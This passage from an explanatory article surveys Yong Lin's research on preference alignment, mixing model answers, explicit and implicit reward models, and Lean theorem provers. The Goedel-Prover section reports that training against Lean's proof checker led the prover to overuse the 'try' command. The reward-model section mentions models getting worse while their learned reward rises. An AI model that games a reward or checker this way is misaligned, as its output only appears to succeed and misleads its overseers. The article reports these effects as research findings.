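The pair (v₁, v₂) is a direction, meaning that v₁² + v₂² = 1, so only the balance between the two numbers can change, not their overall size. As an invented example, suppose a long answer scores 80 for helpfulness and 70 for verbosity, and a short one scores 70 and 30.

| Direction | Long answer | Short answer | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0): only helpfulness counts | 80 | 70 | Long |
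| (0.8, −0.6): length counts against an answer | 64 − 42 = 22 | 56 − 18 = 38 | Short |

For each prompt, the team sampled five directions and had the model write 16 answers for each direction. They kept the answer with the highest R and fine-tuned the model on it, with the direction included in the model's instructions. They repeated this for four rounds, which produced a single model that adjusts its answers to the numbers it receives.

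Earlier methods also let users choose, but they had drawbacks. With SteerLM, the user sets target scores, such as 10 for helpfulness and 1 for verbosity, which may be impossible to achieve together. For example, nobody can write a helpful summary of *Romeo and Juliet* in a few words. When the user gives a direction instead, the model only has to find the best available compromise. Another method, "rewarded soups", is close to Lin's work on averaging. It trains one model for each goal and averages their weights in the proportions the user wants, so the developer has to store several models and blend them again for each new preference.

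The team tested DPA on Mistral-7B against SteerLM and a DPO-trained version of the same model. DPA balanced helpfulness and brevity better than either when scored by the team's own reward model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own, DPA beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO. The second test is more informative because the judge in the first was the reward model that had selected DPA's training answers. The team similarly notes that fitting one judge closely doesn't guarantee a high score from another.

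DPA therefore gives users control over length with little loss of quality, but the tests cover only two attributes. Adding more, such as harmlessness, would require a reward model that scores each one well, and the team warns that DPA could magnify any bias in those scores. To limit the alignment tax, they used replay instead of averaging, drawing about 15% of each round's fine-tuning data from older responses.

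### One strong model or several

Lin's earlier work favored diversity because models that make different mistakes can correct one another. Mixture-of-Agents applies a similar idea to written answers. Several language models, the proposers, each answer a question, and another model, the aggregator, combines their answers. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported that a mixture of open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4 Omni.

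In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked whether the method needed different models. Their alternative, Self-MoA, takes all the proposed answers from the single best model, which answers somewhat differently each time. Six answers from WizardLM-2-8x22B, combined by the same aggregator, scored 65.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 59.1% for a mixture of six models. Most of the models in the mixture were much weaker: WizardLM alone scored 53.1%, while the other five scored between 25.4% and 43.9%. However, the 59.1% is for a mixture with two layers, and Self-MoA is only slightly ahead of the 65.1% reported in the original Mixture-of-Agents paper.

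AlpacaEval tests general instructions, and one model can be best at nearly all of them. Combining different models should help more when each has its own specialty, so the team also tried three small models, specializing in general knowledge, code and mathematics. They tested 13 mixtures, each with six answers and the general model as aggregator. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | General knowledge (MMLU) | Code (CRUX) | Mathematics (MATH) |
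|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, one answer | 66.2 | 49.5 | 69.6 |
| Best of the 13 mixtures | 68.9 | 47.0 | 67.6 |
| Self-MoA, general model as aggregator | 69.0 | 50.8 | 68.4 |
| Self-MoA, best model as aggregator | 69.0 | 52.6 | 69.8 |

Self-MoA beat every mixture on every task, but it had the advantage of using the right specialist each time, and in practice a developer may not know which model is best for a given question. When the team combined the three tasks into one, two mixtures beat Self-MoA, by 0.17 and 0.35 percentage points. In mathematics, combining answers hardly helped. The specialist scored 69.6% with one answer and 69.8% when it combined its own answers, and the general model made the specialist's answers worse.

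In more than 200 experiments, Li and colleagues found that results improved with both the quality and the diversity of the proposed answers, but depended more on quality. A majority vote illustrates how weaker models can hurt results. If three models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 78% of the time. If two of them are right only 55% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time, less often than the 70% model alone.

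This is consistent with Lin's work on image classifiers, where the gain from diversity came from combining models of similar quality. But it narrows the advice from that work, since adding a different model is worthwhile only if it is nearly as good as the existing ones.

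## Reward models and proof checkers as judges of model output

Many of Lin's alignment experiments relied on a reward model, and in 2024 he began to study when such models give wrong scores. At Princeton he also began working on mathematical proofs, where a program can judge the output instead of a reward model.

### Explicit and implicit rewards

An explicit reward model is usually a language model with a new output layer. A language model converts a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers, its hidden representation, and normally uses them to predict the next token. The new layer turns the same list into a single score. Training uses pairs of answers to a prompt x, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻), and minimizes the loss

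−ln σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here r is the score, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss decreases as the preferred answer's score rises further above the other answer's.

DPO needs no scoring layer, but the model it trains still defines a reward implicitly:

r(x, y) = β · ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

π(y | x) is the probability the trained model gives to answer y, π₀(y | x) is the starting model's probability for it, and β is a fixed positive number. If training doubles an answer's probability, its reward is β ln 2, or about 0.69β. If training halves the probability, the reward is −0.69β.

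Developers can therefore rank new answers with a DPO-trained model, without training a second model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reported early signs that DPO handles unfamiliar data about as well as PPO, but called for a fuller study.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared implicit and explicit reward models during Lin's internship at Apple, in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained both kinds on the same preference data, starting from three language models with 2 to 7 billion weights. They then measured how often each model scored the preferred answer higher, on new examples from the same collection and on five other collections.

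On familiar data, explicit and implicit reward models performed about equally well, with the explicit model more accurate in 52% of comparisons. On unfamiliar data, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons. The implicit models' accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst. The gap also appeared when the team changed only the prompts (from Reddit posts to news articles) or only the source of the answers.

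To test whether this matters for training, the team put a model with 2 billion parameters through two more rounds of DPO on its own answers, ranked by either an explicit or an implicit reward model. Its win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with explicit rewards and to 11.1% with implicit ones. This was a single experiment on a small model, and none of the team's main tests covered code or mathematical reasoning.

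### Why implicit rewards fail on new wording

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) rejected other researchers' suggestion that an implicit reward model has a harder job because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. They tested it on finding a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start, a task where checking an answer is much easier than writing one. An implicit reward model picked the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, against 98.0% for an explicit one, yet it couldn't produce a single correct route.

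This is possible because the formula bases the reward on how much training changed an answer's probability, not on how large that probability is. If training raises a correct answer's probability from one in a billion to two in a billion, the reward is 0.69β, but the model will still almost never write that answer. The team accepts that the difficulty of writing may still explain why DPO sometimes produces weaker language models than RLHF.

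The team's explanation is that implicit rewards depend too much on exact words. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, so if a model learns to prefer "Yes", other tokens lose probability. "Sure" may be among them even though it means the same, and its implicit reward then falls. An explicit model scores answers from their hidden representations, which tend to be similar for answers with similar meanings, so a higher score for "Yes" usually raises the score for "Sure" too. The team proved that, for one-token answers and fixed hidden representations, an implicit reward model never does better than chance on tokens missing from its training data.

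In a simple experiment, the preferred answers agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original answers perfectly. When the team paraphrased the answers, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit models scored about 2%, far worse than guessing. The implicit models had relied on the exact words, a spurious feature like color in Lin's image experiments.

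Tests on more realistic data, with six language models, gave a less one-sided picture. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat examples | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Chat answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | New examples from the same set | 97.1 | 97.2 |
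| Mathematics | Mathematics from another set | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The explicit models had a clear advantage when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. They had no advantage when the subject changed, and the implicit models trained on chat were ten points better on mathematics and code. The team has no explanation for that and expects that other factors are involved. The result doesn't contradict the Apple study's main tests, which stayed within chat, summarization and similar tasks. The two papers disagree about familiar chat data, where the Apple study found that the two kinds of model performed about equally, possibly because the papers used mostly different language models.

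### A more robust explicit reward model

Explicit reward models also lose accuracy on unfamiliar data. One cause may be the new output layer, which starts with random weights. Early in training, its errors can lead to changes in the rest of the network that damage useful hidden representations. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), with Lin as a co-author, proposed a remedy in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. They keep the original text-writing layer next to the scoring layer and train both, with the combined loss

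(1 − α) · (reward loss) + α · (text loss)

The text loss keeps the hidden representations useful for generating text. Its simplest version, which trains the model to assign high probability to preferred answers, was also the most stable.

With 400,000 training pairs, accuracy rose from 72.1% to 73.2% on familiar data and from 73.4% to 79.8% on HHH-Alignment, an unfamiliar test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. With a tenth of the data, the gain on HHH-Alignment was larger, from 70.3% to 78.7%. A group of three ordinary reward models trained on the full data reached 76.8% on that test and scored slightly higher than the new method on another unfamiliar test, but training the group takes three times as much computation. The team also found that language models trained with the new scores were less likely to get worse while their reward increased. However, the team measured whether they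 got worse using a larger reward model, which is also a learned model.

### Training on proofs that pass

Lean is a programming language and proof checker. A Lean file states a theorem in exact notation and gives a proof, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, rather than estimating its quality. This makes it attractive for judging model output during training, but training requires many formal statements. Lean Workbook, one of the main public collections, had 140,000 statements, and only 15,700 had published proofs.

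In *Goedel-Prover* (February 2025), Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) made their own from ordinary math problems:

1. They fine-tuned two translators, one on Lean Workbook and one on translations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each translator wrote eight formal versions of each of 928,000 problems.
2. Lean checked that each version was valid code. A language model then judged four times whether it kept the problem's meaning, and the team discarded versions with fewer than two favorable verdicts. They kept at most one version per translator, which left 1.64 million statements.
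3. An existing prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, wrote 16 proofs for each statement, and Lean checked them. The team kept one correct proof for each statement solved.
4. They fine-tuned a model on these proofs, used it to attempt the statements again, and added any new proofs to the collection. After eight rounds they had proofs of more than 800,000 statements.

Using two translators helped because small differences in notation can affect whether the prover succeeds. For one problem about even functions, the prover succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts on one translator's version and in none on the other's. A prover trained on both styles scored 57.6% on miniF2F, a set of high-school competition problems, compared with 56.5% and 56.2% for provers trained on only one style.

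Those figures are for pass@32, the share of problems for which at least one of 32 attempts succeeds. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 scored 50.0%. Goedel-Prover also solved seven of the 644 undergraduate competition problems in PutnamBench, about 1%, with 512 attempts per problem. That tied for first place on the public leaderboard.

The team also tried DPO and reinforcement learning on the finished prover, using Lean's proof checks as the reward. Both raised pass@32 to just over 60%, but the proofs used "try", a command that attempts a step and continues even if it fails, much more often. After DPO, the average proof contained 10.9 of them, up from 1.5. With 3,200 attempts, reinforcement learning's advantage shrank from 3 points to 0.4. An exact checker rejects wrong proofs, but training with it can still make a model overuse such commands or produce less varied proofs.

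### Goedel-Prover-V2

In August 2025, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) followed with *Goedel-Prover-V2*, which has versions with 8 and 32 billion weights. It learned from long written reasoning as well as finished proofs, and had three main additions.

The first was a set of practice problems of graded difficulty. When the prover failed on a problem, the team extracted unfinished steps from its attempt and used them as smaller problems. They also had a language model write easier versions of unsolved problems and harder versions of solved ones. Some of the new statements were false, so the team added their negations.

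The team also trained the prover to correct itself. When Lean rejects a proof, the model receives the error messages and writes a new version, up to twice in the main tests. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 88.1% on miniF2F at pass@32 without correction and 90.4% with it. Each corrected attempt can include three proofs, so the budgets aren't equal, but the model needed 128 uncorrected attempts to reach 90.5%. When the model had to retry without the error messages, the results were clearly worse.

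Some of the progress since the first Goedel-Prover comes from stronger starting models, and the miniF2F version in these tests had corrections to some faulty problems. The gains on PutnamBench were also large:

| Prover | Attempts per problem | Solved, of 644 |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover | 512 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (671 billion weights) | 32 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (671 billion weights) | 1,024 | 47 |
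| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 32 | 43 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 with correction | 32 | 57 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 with correction | 184 | 86 |

This was a record for open models only. Seed-Prover, a closed system from the same summer, solved 331, probably with far more computation.

The last addition was model averaging, which Lin had earlier used to reduce the alignment tax. Late in training, the prover got better at solving problems in a single attempt but worse at solving them at least once in 32 attempts, and averaging was meant to restore the variety it had lost. A hypothetical prover that always solves 80% of problems and never solves the rest scores 80% with any number of attempts. One with a 10% chance of solving each problem on each attempt scores 10% with one attempt but about 97% (1 − 0.9³²) with 32.

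After each main stage of training, the team averaged the new weights with those of the starting model. They compared mixtures containing 60% to 90% of the trained model. The paper at one point gives these figures as the starting model's share, but that doesn't fit its formula or results. A larger share of the starting model lowered the success rate of single attempts. With 32 attempts, an intermediate mixture did best, and the benefit was larger when the prover could correct itself.

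### Small changes that defeat provers

A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a prover can handle simple variations. Zhao, Geng and colleagues (2025), including Lin, tested this in *Ineq-Comp* with 75 fairly easy inequalities. They changed each one in two ways, and anyone who can prove the original should find both new versions easy. One example starts from a + b ≥ 2√(ab), which holds for all positive a and b. Multiplying it by a copy with new letters gives (a + b)(c + d) ≥ 4√(abcd), and replacing a and b with their squares gives a² + b² ≥ 2ab.

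On 25 inequalities of this family, the first Goedel-Prover solved 48.6% of the originals at pass@32, but only 14.0% of the rewritten versions and 0.4% of the doubled ones. Even with 3,200 attempts, it solved only one of the 25 doubled problems. The smaller version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 declined less, from 75.0% to 58.6% on the doubled problems, possibly because its training included splitting problems into parts.

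OpenAI's o3 could usually solve such problems in ordinary language, so the mathematics was not the obstacle. Several general-purpose models struggled even when given the full Lean proof of the original problem. After the team fine-tuned Goedel-Prover on about 8,000 examples of such changes, it solved 56% of the doubled problems in the family it had trained on but barely improved on other inequalities. Lin had studied the same weakness in image classifiers. The inequality study came out before Goedel-Prover-V2, so it is unknown whether graded problems help with this weakness.

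### Automated proof in 2026

By mid-2026, the Goedel-Prover records had been far surpassed. In *Goedel-Architect*, Chung, Cai and colleagues (2026) reported solving 99.2% of miniF2F and 508 of 672 problems on an enlarged PutnamBench. Using ordinary-language proofs as a guide and up to four attempts, they solved all of miniF2F and 597 PutnamBench problems. Jin, Chen and Arora co-wrote the paper, but Yong Lin did not; the Lin listed is Hongzhou Lin of Amazon.

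Goedel-Architect uses a general-purpose open model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, instead of a specially trained prover. The model drafts a plan of smaller results leading up to the theorem and tries to prove each one in Lean. It then revises the plan wherever a proof fails, up to 16 times on PutnamBench. It solved 200 problems with the first plan and another 308 after revision. A full run cost $294. The original Goedel-Prover team had tried a simpler method of this kind in 2025, but it solved only 76 practice problems, compared with 158 for a prover working alone.

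Some closed systems now solve more than 99% of PutnamBench, according to Chung and colleagues, and the field has moved on from competition problems to research. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, lists Fermat's Last Theorem and the blowup of the Navier–Stokes equations under an outside force among the theorems with complete formal proofs. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can verify their own papers.

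### What Lean cannot check

Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. If a translator adds two conditions that contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, so Lean will correctly accept a proof of a useless theorem.

Both Goedel-Prover projects ran into incorrect formal statements. The first prover was originally credited with solving eight PutnamBench problems, but the team dropped one after learning that its formal statement was wrong. For the second project, people examined a sample of the statements that remained unsolved and found that more than 80% were bad translations. The team's new translator got 228 of 300 problems right, compared with 161 for a rival, but still got about a quarter wrong. Language models also do most of the checking of whether translations preserve meaning, so the training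 depends on a learned judge. *Gödel's Poetry* (Davis, 2025), which builds on Goedel-Prover-V2, also depends on one, a separate language model that can reject translations.

The question now affects published mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises readers to run several tests before relying on AI-written Lean code, and notes that Lean itself has had a soundness bug. A correct formal proof may also differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that this happened with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. Their objection doesn't undermine the computer-checked theorem, but it means that the Lean code doesn't verify the argument in the paper.
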